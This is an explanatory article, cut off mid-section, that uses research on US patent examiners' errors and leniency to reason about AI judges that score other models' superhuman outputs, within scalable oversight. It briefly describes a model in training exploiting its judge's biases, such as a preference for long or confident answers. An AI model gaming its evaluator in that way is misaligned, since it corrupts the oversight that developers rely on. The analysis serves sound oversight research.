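# What patent examination data teaches about AI judges of superhuman outputs

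## What patent examiners and AI judges do

A patent examiner is a government official, usually trained as an engineer or scientist, who decides whether an invention qualifies for a patent, which is the right to exclude others from making, using or selling it, generally for up to 20 years. An AI judge is an AI model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects work, usually that of another AI model. Both judge technical work with limited effort, and both usually move on without learning whether they were right. Examiners have been doing this for much longer, and millions of their decisions are on record. Economists and legal scholars have used those records to work out how the verdicts go wrong. Developers now use AI judges on work that people cannot check themselves, so it matters how much of this research also applies to AI judges.

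The American records come from the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the USPTO received about 527,000 new applications and granted about 365,000 patents in fiscal year 2024, and had 8,944 examiners at the end of that year.

### One application, from filing to decision

Hans Oetiker's patent application for a hose clamp is a convenient example because it reached the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992) recounts what happened to it.

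An application has two main parts. The specification describes the invention and how to make and use it, and the claims define what the applicant wants to own. Oetiker already held a patent on a similar metal clamp. His new application added a hook that held the clamp together before assembly and came undone by itself when somebody tightened the clamp. Twenty claims were in dispute. The office tests an invention against earlier patents and publications, called prior art. Applicants must disclose any prior art they know of that matters to the decision, but they do not have to search for it.

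Contractors then classify the application by technology, and it goes to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same field. *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*, by the legal scholars Frakes and Wasserman, describes interviews with former supervisors of these units, who said they assigned applications at random and did not evaluate them first. Officials told GAO that supervisors go by each examiner's workload, not the difficulty of the application or the examiner's skills. On either account, two examiners in one unit should receive applications of about the same quality on average, so a lasting gap between their grant rates is evidence of a difference between the examiners.

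The assumption that applications are assigned to examiners at random looks fairly safe for older data, but researchers would need to check it for applications filed since 2020. In October 2020 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began to route applications automatically, by matching their classification to each examiner's past portfolio. It paused the change in August 2022 after examiners complained of receiving applications they were not qualified to examine, according to *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. Yet *909 Routing and Docketing of Applications*, a chapter of the office's manual on a page last modified in March 2026, describes automated routing to individual examiners as the normal procedure. It is unclear from the published accounts which method the office uses today.

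The examiner now reads the application and searches the prior art, which takes somewhere between 40 and 50 percent of the available time by GAO's figures. Four legal tests decide the outcome:

- **Eligible subject matter.** The invention must be a useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter. Laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas don't qualify. A hose clamp passes easily.
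- **Novelty.** Nobody may have disclosed the same thing before. An earlier clamp with every feature that Oetiker claimed would have sunk his claims.
- **Non-obviousness.** The step beyond the prior art must not have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field.
- **Clear disclosure.** The application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and the claims must have clear boundaries.

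An examiner can judge subject matter and disclosure largely from the application itself, but novelty and non-obviousness depend on what else exists. An examiner can prove that an invention is old by finding one document that describes it, but can't prove that it is new, because even a long search could have missed such a document.

The examiner sends the result to the applicant in an office action, a written decision with reasons. Most first office actions reject at least some claims. The applicant then argues against the rejection or amends the claims, and the examiner reviews the application again and either allows it or issues a final rejection. Most patents issue only after the claims are amended, so the examiner has often led the applicant to narrow an application before accepting it.

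Oetiker's examiner rejected the claims as obvious, combining Oetiker's earlier clamp with a patent on a plastic hook-and-eye fastener for clothing. He reasoned that garments commonly use hooks, so somebody with a clamp problem would look there. Oetiker argued back, and the examiner issued a final rejection. After a final rejection, an applicant can still pay to restart the examination or appeal within the office, today to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB). Oetiker appealed. The board of that time sided with the examiner, but the Federal Circuit reversed because nobody had shown that a person trying to fasten a hose clamp would turn to garment fasteners. The court also warned that examiners already know the invention when they search, and that hindsight makes the combination seem obvious.

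### Hours, counts and signatures

Examiners have an average of about 20 hours per application, from first reading to last reply. The USPTO measures their output in units called counts. Each application is worth 2 counts in total, according to the office's public presentation *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). The first office action earns 1.25 counts and later steps earn at most 0.5 each, so examiners earn most of the credit early, regardless of how the applicant responds.

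To set an examiner's hours, the office divides a base time of roughly 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology, by a factor for the examiner's federal pay grade. The factor is 0.55 at GS-5 (the lowest grade for examiners), 1.0 at GS-12 and 1.45 at GS-15. For a technology with a base time of 19 hours, a GS-5 examiner gets nearly 35 hours and a GS-15 examiner gets about 13. Experience and time pressure therefore rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

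Output and quality each make up 40 percent of an examiner's rating for fiscal year 2026. A fully successful output rating now requires 100 percent of the target, up from 95, and anything under 90 percent is "unacceptable". GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that the office has also required examiners to review more applications, reduced their training and expanded its AI search tools to cut its backlog, which was still about 756,000 unexamined applications in August.

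A primary examiner reviews and approves a junior examiner's office actions before they go out. Senior examiners who complete a signatory program can sign their own, and for a long time most of their decisions reached applicants without a second review. Since fiscal year 2026, USPTO supervisors have briefly reviewed every first office action by a senior examiner before mailing, checking the independent claims and any dependent claims the examiner means to allow. Older data on senior examiners therefore describe people who worked more independently than senior examiners do now.

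### The presumption in the applicant's favour

Much of what follows depends on the rule that a patent application is presumed valid until the examiner shows otherwise. (This is separate from the presumption of validity for granted patents, which applies when someone challenges one in court.) The examiner carries the initial burden of making a *prima facie* case, meaning a stated ground for rejection that would stand if nobody answered it. If the examiner makes one, the burden of replying passes to the applicant, and the examiner then decides on the whole record, by the weight of the evidence. If the examiner makes none, the Federal Circuit held, the applicant is entitled to the patent. One of the three judges, S. Jay Plager, added in a separate opinion that the applicant also wins when the evidence is evenly balanced, and that "the examiner cannot sit mum" and leave the applicant to guess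 at the objection.

Frakes and Wasserman point out that an examiner who fails to find and state a reason for rejection within the allotted time has to grant the patent. Suppose an examiner has a 50 percent chance of finding the document that rules out a bad application in ten hours of searching, and a 70 percent chance in twenty. Halving the time from twenty hours to ten then raises the share of bad applications that get through from 30 percent to 50 percent. The lost hours matter much less for a good application, because there is no such document to find. A shortage of effort therefore pushes verdicts towards acceptance, as well as making them noisier. Frakes and Wasserman's data suggest that tighter time limits do produce extra grants.

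Examiners can also wrongly reject an application, as Oetiker's examiner did. But that rejection rested on a bad argument, and the applicant had a strong incentive to contest it.

### What an AI judge does

An AI judge is typically a language model that receives a task, an output and a standard. The output might be code, a proof or a research summary, and the standard might be a list of criteria, a reference answer or just an instruction to look for mistakes. The model usually writes out its reasoning and then returns a score, a preference between two outputs, or a verdict. If it returns a score, someone has to choose the passing threshold.

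Developers use these verdicts mainly in training, in evaluation and at release. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the model that produced the output changes to earn more of it. In evaluation, the verdicts are combined to measure how good a model is. At release, they determine what goes ahead, as when an AI judge approves a change to a program without a human reading it. The harm from a wrong verdict depends on the use. It distorts the measurement in evaluation, but if it recurs in training, the model learns to repeat whatever earned it.

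The developer's instructions, rather than a statute, determine what an AI judge does when it finds nothing wrong, and developers often set this default without noticing. "Accept unless you find an error" reproduces the examiner's presumption, so a judge that checks too little will accept too much. If the instruction is "Reject unless you can verify every step", the same lack of effort will lead the judge to reject good work. This default is the first thing to check before applying a finding about examiners to an AI judge.

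For many outputs, an AI judge is a convenience, because a person could do the checking instead. The harder case is superhuman output, which is work whose correctness people cannot settle by inspecting it themselves with a reasonable amount of time and money. The work may be too long to read, it may need expertise that few people have, or its correctness may depend on an experiment that would take years. The term refers only to people's ability to check the work, so a superhuman output can be wrong. Some difficult work is not superhuman in this sense. If a proof is in a form that a proof checker such as Lean can verify mechanically, people can rely on the checker and need only judge whether the formal statement means what they intended.

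Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) proposed a way to study it before such systems existed. Researchers choose tasks on which human specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models both fail. The non-specialists then attempt the tasks with help from a model they know to be unreliable, and researchers grade their answers against the specialists' answers. The paper's trial used two sets of questions, one of them a timed reading test. Participants who could chat with the model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did by themselves.

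That result is old and comes from weak models, and it shows only that the method can work where an answer key exists. The design is still a useful guide to what patent data can offer. An examiner with 20 hours is roughly like the time-limited participant, and a longer search, a second patent office or a court can stand in for the specialist.

### Errors, leniency and skill

Suppose three judges each rule on the same 100 pieces of work, of which 60 meet the standard and 40 fail it.

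| Judge | Good work accepted (of 60) | False rejections | False acceptances (of 40) | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 54 | 6 | 16 | 70% |
| Strict | 36 | 24 | 4 | 40% |
| Random | 42 | 18 | 28 | 70% |

A false acceptance is accepting work that fails the standard, such as granting an invalid patent, and a false rejection is rejecting work that meets it. Leniency is the share of randomly assigned cases that a judge accepts. Skill is how well a judge separates good work from bad, at any level of leniency. One simple measure of skill is the acceptance rate for good work minus the acceptance rate for bad work. A lenient judge who accepts 90 percent of good work and 40 percent of bad work is as skilled by this measure as a strict judge who accepts 60 percent and 10 percent, because both have a gap of 50 points. They differ only in leniency. A judge who accepts 70 percent of cases at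 random has no skill, but is as lenient as the first judge if 60 percent of the work is good.

Ordinary records show only the last column. Filling in the others requires knowing which 60 cases were good, and nobody knows that for most patents or most superhuman outputs. But the records can show where two judges disagree. If the strict judge accepts nothing that the lenient one rejects, then there are 30 marginal cases, which the lenient judge accepts and the strict judge rejects. Here 18 of them are good and 12 are bad, so sending every case to the strict judge would prevent 12 false acceptances but cause 18 false rejections. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

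The patent office's leniency is hard to measure because rejected applicants can file again. Published estimates of the USPTO's grant rate range from below 50 percent to as high as 97 percent, and Frakes and Wasserman attribute much of the difficulty to how researchers treat repeat filings. An AI judge's leniency is also hard to measure when a model can resubmit. If a judge wrongly accepts a bad output 10 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten bad attempts about 65 percent of the time.

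### How far the two jobs match

No published study appears to apply examiner data to AI judges. *Supervising unreliable experts*, a blog post by yondonfu, makes a more general comparison between scalable oversight and the way organisations manage specialists who know more than their managers. It discusses peer review, reporting lines and deliberate attempts to find faults, but contains no patent data. Any conclusion about AI judges drawn from examiner data is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on which features of the examiner's job produce the error in question.

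The most obvious similarity between patent examiners and AI judges is that both can spend only limited effort on each case. An examiner has limited hours, and an AI judge has a computation budget that caps how much it can read, search and reason before it must answer. Somebody else sets these limits, usually with the number of cases in mind.

Patent examiners and AI judges both get little feedback on their decisions, and the feedback examiners get is skewed toward rejections. Applicants who dispute a rejection respond within the same proceeding, so the examiner hears their objections. Owners of wrongly granted patents don't complain, and only a small, unrepresentative share of patents is challenged later. An AI judge in a training run may get no feedback on individual verdicts.

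Patent applicants and AI models in training can both put pressure on their judges. Examiners in some of GAO's focus groups said that applicants exploit the count system by filing very broad claims, waiting for the first office action, and then rewriting the claims when the examiner has little time left. One examiner put the time for a final rejection at four hours. USPTO officials acknowledged the practice but attributed it to applicants often not knowing, when they file, which version of an invention will be worth money. A model can exploit its judge without planning to. If the judge rewards long or confident answers, training will produce more of them. The pressure is stronger in training because an applicant gets only a few rounds with one examiner, while a training run can put a very large number of outputs before the same judge.

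AI judges differ from patent examiners mostly because they are software. A developer can copy an AI judge, rerun it on the same case and reset it so that it doesn't remember the case. Researchers can't do this with an examiner, so they have had to infer an examiner's leniency from hundreds of different applications. They can measure an AI judge's consistency directly by submitting the same work twice or by changing a single feature of it, and some questions that took years of patent data to answer would take an afternoon this way.

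Copying a judge also has a drawback, because the copies share its faults. The nearly 9,000 patent examiners have different habits, so an argument that gets past one may fail with another. Suppose that a judge misses a certain kind of flaw 40 percent of the time. Three judges who err independently will all miss it in about 6 percent of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Three copies with the same blind spot may all miss it in close to 40 percent of cases, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Patent data offer little evidence about this problem, because no patent office has used thousands of copies of one examiner.

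Examiners also face work that experts can in principle assess. The court disagreed with the examiner and the board about Oetiker's hose clamp, but its judges could understand the clamp, and they settled the question by using common sense to ask where a person with that problem would look for a solution. Most of the errors that patent researchers can detect are ones where someone with more time or a better search reached a different answer. For a superhuman output, there may be nobody who can find the error this way. Patent evidence is therefore strongest on the errors judges make because they do too little work, and much weaker on the errors they would still make with unlimited time.

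## How one judge's verdicts change with time and experience

The best evidence that examiners grant too many patents when they do too little work comes from studies that follow the same examiners for years. Over an examiner's career, the patent office changes how many hours they get and who checks their work, while applications keep arriving more or less at random. If an examiner's grant rate jumps after a promotion, the likely cause is a change in how they judge applications, since the applications probably didn't improve at the same time.

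Leniency drift is a change over time in how readily the same judge accepts work of the same quality. It makes verdicts from different dates hard to compare, because a rising acceptance rate can mean that the work improved or that the judge became more lenient.

### Promotions that cut the hours

Each promotion cuts the time an examiner is allowed per application by about 10 to 15 percent. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the time falls by about half, from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 31.6 at GS-12 and 23.4 at GS-14. It also falls by about half in compound tools, one of the simplest fields, from 19.7 hours at GS-7 to 10.2 at GS-14.

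Frakes and Wasserman (2014; journal version 2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these cuts to test whether examiners grant more patents when they have less time. They collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards that had ended in a grant or an abandonment by July 2012. They matched these to the grades and hiring dates of about 9,000 examiners, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. About 68 percent of the applications ended in a grant.

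The main estimates use about 1.15 million of the applications. Frakes and Wasserman explain in *Online Appendix to Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing* that they dropped examiners who may have joined before 1993, because the rosters didn't show when they had joined. They also dropped the few applications handled at GS-15, where the recorded hours didn't match the official schedule.

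In simplified form, their model is:

chance of a grant = examiner's baseline + effect of the year + effect of the grade + effect of experience

The first two terms are called fixed effects. Because each examiner has a separate baseline, the estimates come from changes within one person's career, so it doesn't matter if naturally lenient people are more likely to be promoted. The year effects remove changes that affect the whole office at once, such as a new director's policy. Patently-O's *The Third Way* (2026) tracks those office-wide changes by plotting the allowance rate from 2005 to 2025 against the directors' tenures. It dates each decision by the examiner's last action, because applicants have three months to pay after an allowance and up to six months to answer a final rejection, and those delays would blur a policy's effect.

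In the simplest version of the model, examiners grant more after every promotion. The rate is 2.8 percentage points higher at GS-9 than at GS-7, and 19.0 points higher at GS-14. Other versions give smaller figures, down to about 9 points:

| What the estimate takes into account | Rise from GS-7 to GS-14 (points) | Part of the rise from GS-12 to GS-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner and year | 19.0 | 8.8 |
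| Examiner, year and experience | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| Examiner, year, technology and application features | 14.4 | 5.9 |
| The same, plus whether the applicant paid to continue after a final rejection | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Examiner and year, only for people who went from GS-7 to GS-14 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

Most of the disagreement concerns the early grades. Only 16 percent of examiners who reach GS-7 stay there for more than a year, so an examiner with GS-7 hours is nearly always a beginner, and the model has little information to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience. When Frakes and Wasserman estimate the effect of experience separately, they find that grant rates rise by 7.6 points between the first two years on the job and the next two. The estimated effect of promotion then falls by 8.2 points, 7.0 of which come from the grades up to GS-12.

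The fourth row adjusts for extra rounds of examination, because they raise the chance of an eventual grant and senior examiners decide more applications that have gone through them. This adjustment may remove too much, since an applicant's decision to continue depends partly on what the examiner did. The last row has the advantage of following the same examiners all the way up the grades, but it has only 48,460 applications and a standard error of 2.7 points. In a larger group followed from GS-11 to GS-14, the rise is 13.0 points, close to the 12.6 points that the simplest version gives for those grades.

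The most dependable part of the result is therefore the rise of roughly 5 to 10 points between GS-12 and GS-14, while hours fall by about a quarter. Many examiners spend several years at these grades, so the effects of experience and promotion are easier to separate. The applications they receive also look more comparable. Frakes and Wasserman tested whether promotion seemed to affect the size of the applicant, which no examiner can change. The share of large applicants was about 4 points higher at GS-11 than at GS-7, which suggests that assignment wasn't quite random among beginners, but it hardly changed from GS-12 upwards.

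Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 60,000 to 80,000 patents a year. This figure is closer to an upper estimate because it uses the 19-point version of the effect.

### From fewer hours to a grant

If examiners with less time grant by default because they find fewer grounds for rejection, promotion should have the largest effect on the rejections that take the most work.

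Obviousness rejections take the most work, because the examiner usually has to find several documents that each disclose part of the invention and then explain why a skilled person would have combined them. They average about 45 percent of an examiner's rejections, but their share is 4.4 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. The examiner's share of the prior art cited in granted patents, a rough measure of searching, averages about 55 percent and falls by 4.0 points between the same grades.

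Both changes fit the explanation, but they are modest compared with the change in grants, and the measures are crude. The records show whether an application received an obviousness rejection, but not how many claims the rejection covered. The citation measure covers only granted patents, and promotion changes which applications are granted, so the group being measured changes too.

A higher grant rate also doesn't prove that examiners make more mistakes. Some of the additional patents might be good applications that the same examiners would have wrongly rejected as beginners. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time get it right on average, and they look for signs that the additional patents are worse than usual. They use three measures:

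- **Renewals.** Owners have to renew a patent to keep it in force. Patents from GS-14 examiners are 22 points less likely to be renewed at four years than patents from GS-7 examiners, and 42 points less likely at eight years.
- **Later citations.** Patents that examiners grant at GS-11 attract about 5 percent more citations from later patents than those they grant at GS-7. The advantage disappears by GS-14, leaving no clear difference from GS-7.
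- **Breadth of influence.** This score is high when the later citations come from many technologies. It too rises until GS-11 and then falls back to about where it started.

These measures reflect a patent's value, which differs from its legal validity. An owner may drop a valid patent on a product nobody buys, or keep paying for an invalid one because it deters competitors.

The estimated drop in renewals is also too large for the additional patents to explain on their own. The study's largest estimates imply that examiners would grant about 54 of every 100 applications at GS-7 and about 73 at GS-14, so 19 of the 73 patents are additional. The study's percentages also imply that owners renewed about 89 percent of GS-7 patents at eight years. If they renewed the original 54 at that rate and none of the additional 19, the average would fall to about 66 percent, a drop of 23 points compared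 with the estimated 42. Something else must be contributing, perhaps a change in the scope of the claims that examiners allow, or the effect of experience, which the renewal estimates don't separate out. The direction of the renewal result supports the claim that marginal grants are worse, but its size shouldn't be relied on much.

### What experience does on its own

Examiners often stay at one grade for years with no change in their hours. Frakes and Wasserman find that grant rates jump at each promotion and eventually decline afterwards, whereas they would keep rising if examiners simply became more lenient with age. In the first years at GS-14, the grant rate is about 11 points higher than in the first years at GS-12. By the fifth or sixth year at GS-14 it has fallen by 2 points, and from the ninth year onwards it is about 7 points lower than in the first years at that grade. The share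 of obviousness rejections drops at promotions and recovers in between.

Examiners seem to get better at building rejections with practice, then lose some of the time they need for it with each promotion. The evidence for this is stronger at GS-14, where more than a fifth of examiners stay for at least eight years, than at GS-12 and GS-13, where few stay long and those who do may be unusual.

With grade held constant, grant rates rise by about 8 percentage points in the first few years of an examiner's career, stay level until about the fifth year, and return to the beginner's level after 14 years. This contradicts *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* (Lemley and Sampat, 2009), which found that grant rates rise steadily with experience, based on about 10,000 applications filed in January 2001.

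The two results differ because Lemley and Sampat compared different examiners at one time, while Frakes and Wasserman followed each examiner over time. Suppose an office hires two people, one who grants 80 percent of applications and one who grants 50 percent, and the strict one quits after three years. The average grant rate is 65 percent among beginners and 80 percent among veterans, although neither person changed. To guard against this, Lemley and Sampat adjusted for whether an examiner stayed at least five years. Frakes and Wasserman found the same steady rise when they compared different examiners in their own data, with and without that adjustment. The upside-down U appeared only when they gave each examiner a separate baseline.

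To tell whether a judge has drifted, it is better to follow that judge over time than to compare experienced judges with new ones, because the comparison can produce a trend that no individual judge shows.

### Whether looser supervision is the real cause

Some promotions also loosen supervision. At a second stage within GS-13, examiners start signing first office actions alone, and at GS-14 they can sign everything. Perhaps they grant more after these promotions because supervisors check less of their work.

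Frakes and Wasserman give several reasons to doubt this. Grant rates already rise with the earlier promotions, which don't change the formal review. Obviousness rejections fall more consistently than other kinds, and rejections for ineligible subject matter or lack of usefulness don't fall at all. An examiner who was just slacking off would have little reason to cut back mainly on obviousness rejections. Supervisors would also have to relax suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tighten up again to produce the fall in grant rates within a grade. Pay can't easily explain the pattern either, because examiners also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates don't rise when they do.

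These arguments make it unlikely that supervision explains the whole rise, but it may explain part of it. In the estimates that account for experience, grant rates rise 5.0 points between GS-7 and the first stage of GS-13, while the hours allotted to an artificial intelligence application fall by 39 percent. Grant rates rise another 5.8 points over the two promotions that loosen review, although hours fall by only 15 percent. Each lost hour may matter more when fewer are left, or the looser review may also contribute. The study can't separate these explanations, and supervisors might also informally relax their review at the earlier promotions.

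*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), a later study of drug patents, offers a better test. Frakes and Wasserman obtained the exact day of each promotion and compared the patents an examiner granted in the year before it with those granted in the year after. They judged quality by whether the European Patent Office, which spends more on each application, also allowed a patent on the same invention. They separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on features such as a slow-release capsule. Chemical structures are easy to search, so time should matter less for active ingredients.

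For secondary patents, the European allowance rate fell by 9.7 percentage points after a promotion, from an average of 86 percent. For active ingredients it fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance. There were only 948 secondary patents and 162 active-ingredient patents in the sample, but the difference between the two groups was statistically clear. Looser supervision alone would presumably have affected both kinds of patent.

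Frakes and Wasserman looked for more evidence that having less time caused the fall. The fall was smaller when the European office had acted first and the American examiner might have had its search report. Examiners whose patents did better in Europe weren't promoted much faster or slower, which counts against the idea that people work carefully to win a promotion and then become less careful. When the American office gave every examiner two more hours per application in February 2010, European allowance rose for secondary patents but not for active-ingredient patents.

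The 2010 change is useful evidence because it was unrelated to examiners' promotions. But it doesn't isolate the effect of hours, because the office also revised how examiners earn credit and how it rated them that year, as the appendix to the earlier study notes. The change had no effect on active ingredients, which makes those other revisions a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out.

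In the drug study, the European allowance rate is flat in the quarters before a promotion, drops at the promotion, stays low for several quarters and then gradually returns to its earlier level. This recovery would explain why the allowance rate in Europe is only about 10 points lower for patents from GS-14 examiners than for patents from GS-11 examiners. If each of the three promotions between those grades lowered the rate permanently by 9.7 points, the gap would be almost 30 points. Yet in the larger study of all technologies, the higher grant rate persists for years after the promotion to GS-14. The two studies measure different things on very different samples, so it remains uncertain whether examiners adapt fully to a cut in hours within a year or only partly.

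The studies are good evidence that having less time leads examiners to grant more bad applications. They are weaker evidence of how many more, or of how much of the effect is permanent. Whether more hours would be worth their cost is a separate question.

### Deadlines push examiners towards rejection

Examiners who are short of time are sometimes less likely to accept an application. They have to meet a production quota every two weeks. *Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) studied nearly 2 million applications and found that examiners finish about half of their first office actions on the last day of that period. On those last days, they were much less likely to allow an application in the first round than on other days.

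This happens because a first rejection isn't final. An examiner in a hurry can send a weak "shotgun" rejection, get credit for it and do the proper review after the applicant replies. A hasty allowance ends the case, so the examiner can't correct it later. Consistent with this, examiners were more likely to admit a mistake later when they had issued the first rejection on the last day. Applicants were able to overcome such rejections, and examiners eventually reviewed these applications almost as carefully as the others. The main harm was a delay of nearly 50 days per application.

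Examiners may instead leave difficult cases until last, and difficult cases may get more rejections. Two pieces of evidence favour procrastination as the explanation. Examiners put off more work as soon as they began to work from home, where supervisors couldn't see them. The pattern also largely disappeared after a 2011 reform added bonuses based on how many days an examiner took to act. *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024) reports that the share of first reviews finished on the last day fell by about half. The first-round allowance rate had been lower on the last day by 60 to 100 percent of the average rate, but after the reform it was about the same as on other days.

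The reform might have made examiners hurry all the time instead. To check, Frakes and Wasserman compared GS-14 examiners, who control when they get credit for their work, with junior examiners, who must wait for a signature and so had less to gain from the new bonuses. Cases moved faster under the senior examiners, and their decisions agreed with the European office's as often as before, with no increase in false acceptances or false rejections. This is reassuring about bonuses for steady work, and it doesn't contradict the promotion studies, because the reform changed when examiners worked but not their hours per application.

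Deadlines and promotions both leave examiners short of time, but examiners reject more under deadlines and accept more after promotions. They seem to choose whichever verdict lets them stop soonest with the least risk. In the first round that is a rejection, because somebody will look at the application again. Once an examiner has used up the time for the whole case without finding a sound objection, it is an acceptance.

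### Habits that examiners learn early

Part of an examiner's leniency seems to date from the first years on the job. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Patent Office Cohorts*, compared examiners by the year they joined. After adjusting for experience, the year of the decision and features of the application, the grant rate of those who joined in 1993 was about 11 percentage points higher than that of those who joined in the late 2000s. The size of that gap depends on assumptions, because hiring year plus years of experience equals the calendar year, so no dataset can separate the effects of all three without them.

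The patent office started a major quality programme in 2003 and 2004 and became stricter about allowing patents. Grant rates then fell somewhat among all examiners, but new recruits started lower and stayed lower than their longer-serving colleagues. Colleagues also influence how often new examiners grant patents. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Learning in the Workplace*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) found that when the grant rate of an examiner's peers is one standard deviation higher, the examiner's own rate in the first two years is 0.15 standard deviations higher. An office can therefore change its official standards many years before all its examiners apply them.

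The patent office is now changing several of these conditions at once. GAO reported in November 2026 that the office wants to bring its backlog below 599,000 applications, from about 838,000 in January 2025. Workloads are heavier, training has been reduced, and more examiners are leaving. The share who leave each year rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6 percent in 2025. GAO's analysis suggests that the office is unlikely to reach its goal before 2031 unless fewer people leave. The examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that the changes could keep departures high and lower the quality of examination. These are informed opinions, and GAO didn't measure a fall in quality.

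The earlier studies suggest that examiners who stay and have less time per case will grant more patents. But when senior examiners leave, beginners replace them, and beginners get more hours per application and grant less. The office's overall grant rate could therefore stay level or even fall while most of its examiners became more lenient, and only a study that follows individual examiners would reveal that change.

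### Effort and version changes in an AI judge

A developer can change how much an AI judge may reason before answering (its reasoning budget) without changing anything else. This avoids the main difficulty of the patent studies, where promotion changes an examiner's hours, pay, experience and supervision at about the same time.

The effect of giving a judge less time should depend on the judge's default verdict. The patent studies can't test a default of rejection, because the law makes granting the default. The closest evidence is the rush of rejections before deadlines, when rejecting is the easiest option.

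A made-up example shows how much the default could matter. A judge reviews 100 outputs, of which 60 are good and 40 are bad. With a large budget, it finds the flaw in 70 percent of the bad outputs and can fully verify 90 percent of the good ones. With a small budget, these rates fall to 50 and 60 percent. For simplicity, the example assumes that the judge never finds a flaw in a good output or verifies a bad one.

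| Instruction | Budget | Good outputs accepted (of 60) | Bad outputs accepted (of 40) | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unless you find an error | Large | 60 | 12 | 72% |
| Accept unless you find an error | Small | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| Reject unless you verify every step | Large | 54 | 0 | 54% |
| Reject unless you verify every step | Small | 36 | 0 | 36% |

The same cut in effort makes the judge more lenient under one instruction and stricter under the other. A real judge will make false acceptances and false rejections under either instruction, so an experiment has to count the two separately, on cases with known answers. The acceptance rate could stay the same while both errors became more common.

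AI judges plausibly behave like examiners here, because the explanation requires only that finding a flaw takes effort and that finding nothing leads to acceptance. The comparison is weaker for an AI judge without search tools. An examiner spends much of the additional time searching for documents that the applicant didn't supply, while such a judge can only think longer about the output, which won't help if the flaw depends on a fact the judge doesn't have. Longer reasoning might also lead it to invent objections or abandon correct ones, and examiner data can't show how often either happens.

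Superhuman outputs add a further difficulty because nobody knows the correct verdicts. A developer can still rerun the judge with a larger budget and examine the verdicts that change. If the judge now rejects an output and identifies a specific step as wrong, people may be able to check that step even if they couldn't check the whole output. New acceptances are harder to audit because the judge has no specific error to identify.

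The evidence on experience carries over less well. An AI judge with fixed weights and no memory doesn't learn from its cases, so it doesn't improve like an examiner who builds better rejections after five years at the same grade. Its leniency changes when somebody replaces the model, rewrites the instructions or alters the budget. Replacing the model is a little like hiring a new generation of examiners, except that a developer can replace every copy of a judge overnight, while the patent office takes decades to replace its staff.

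The developer can measure the effect of such a change if the old version is still available. Suppose an AI judge accepted 60 percent of outputs last month and accepts 70 percent this month, but both the judge and the model producing the outputs have changed. If the old judge accepts 62 percent of the new outputs, then 2 points of the increase come from the outputs and 8 from the new judge. Those 8 points may be leniency drift, or the new judge may be better at recognising good work, and the developer needs cases with known answers to find out which. Without the old judge, the developer would have to estimate drift statistically, as patent researchers do because they can't test how an examiner would have judged this year's applications in 2002.

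## How much the verdict depends on who judges

An applicant's chance of getting a patent depends partly on which examiner reviews the application. Feng and Jaravel's *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) uses records of about 10,000 American examiners from 2001 to 2015. The average examiner granted 55 percent of applications, but the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, so grant rates of 30 percent and 80 percent were both fairly ordinary.

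Luck accounts for little of this spread. The median examiner handled 119 applications, and at that caseload luck would produce a standard deviation of less than 5 points if all examiners judged identically. Differences between fields probably account for more, because applications in some technologies are stronger than in others. To find out how much comes from the examiners, researchers compare examiners who received similar applications.

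### Comparing examiners within an art unit

If supervisors assign applications without regard to quality, a lasting gap between the grant rates of two examiners in the same art unit reflects a difference between the examiners. Economists call a study that relies on such gaps a leniency design.

Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, asked roughly two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors how applications were assigned to examiners. Supervisors mostly assigned them by the last digit of the serial number. The office numbers applications in order of arrival, so an examiner who receives every application ending in 3 gets a nearly random sample. A minority of supervisors gave the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner had just finished one.

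Even when assignment is random, researchers using a leniency design should measure an examiner's leniency without counting the application they are studying, as Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026) explain in *Leniency Designs*. If an examiner has only ten applications, a single grant raises the examiner's grant rate by 10 percentage points. A strong application would then make its own examiner look lenient, and the researcher would mistake the application's strength for an effect of the examiner. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of startups with a method that avoids this problem. They confirmed that winning a patent leads a startup to file more patents later, but the size and precision of the estimates changed.

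### What the comparisons found

In an early study, *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2002) took 182 patents whose validity the Federal Circuit had ruled on between 1997 and 2000. They identified the 196 examiners who had worked on them and collected nearly 300,000 other patents those examiners had handled.

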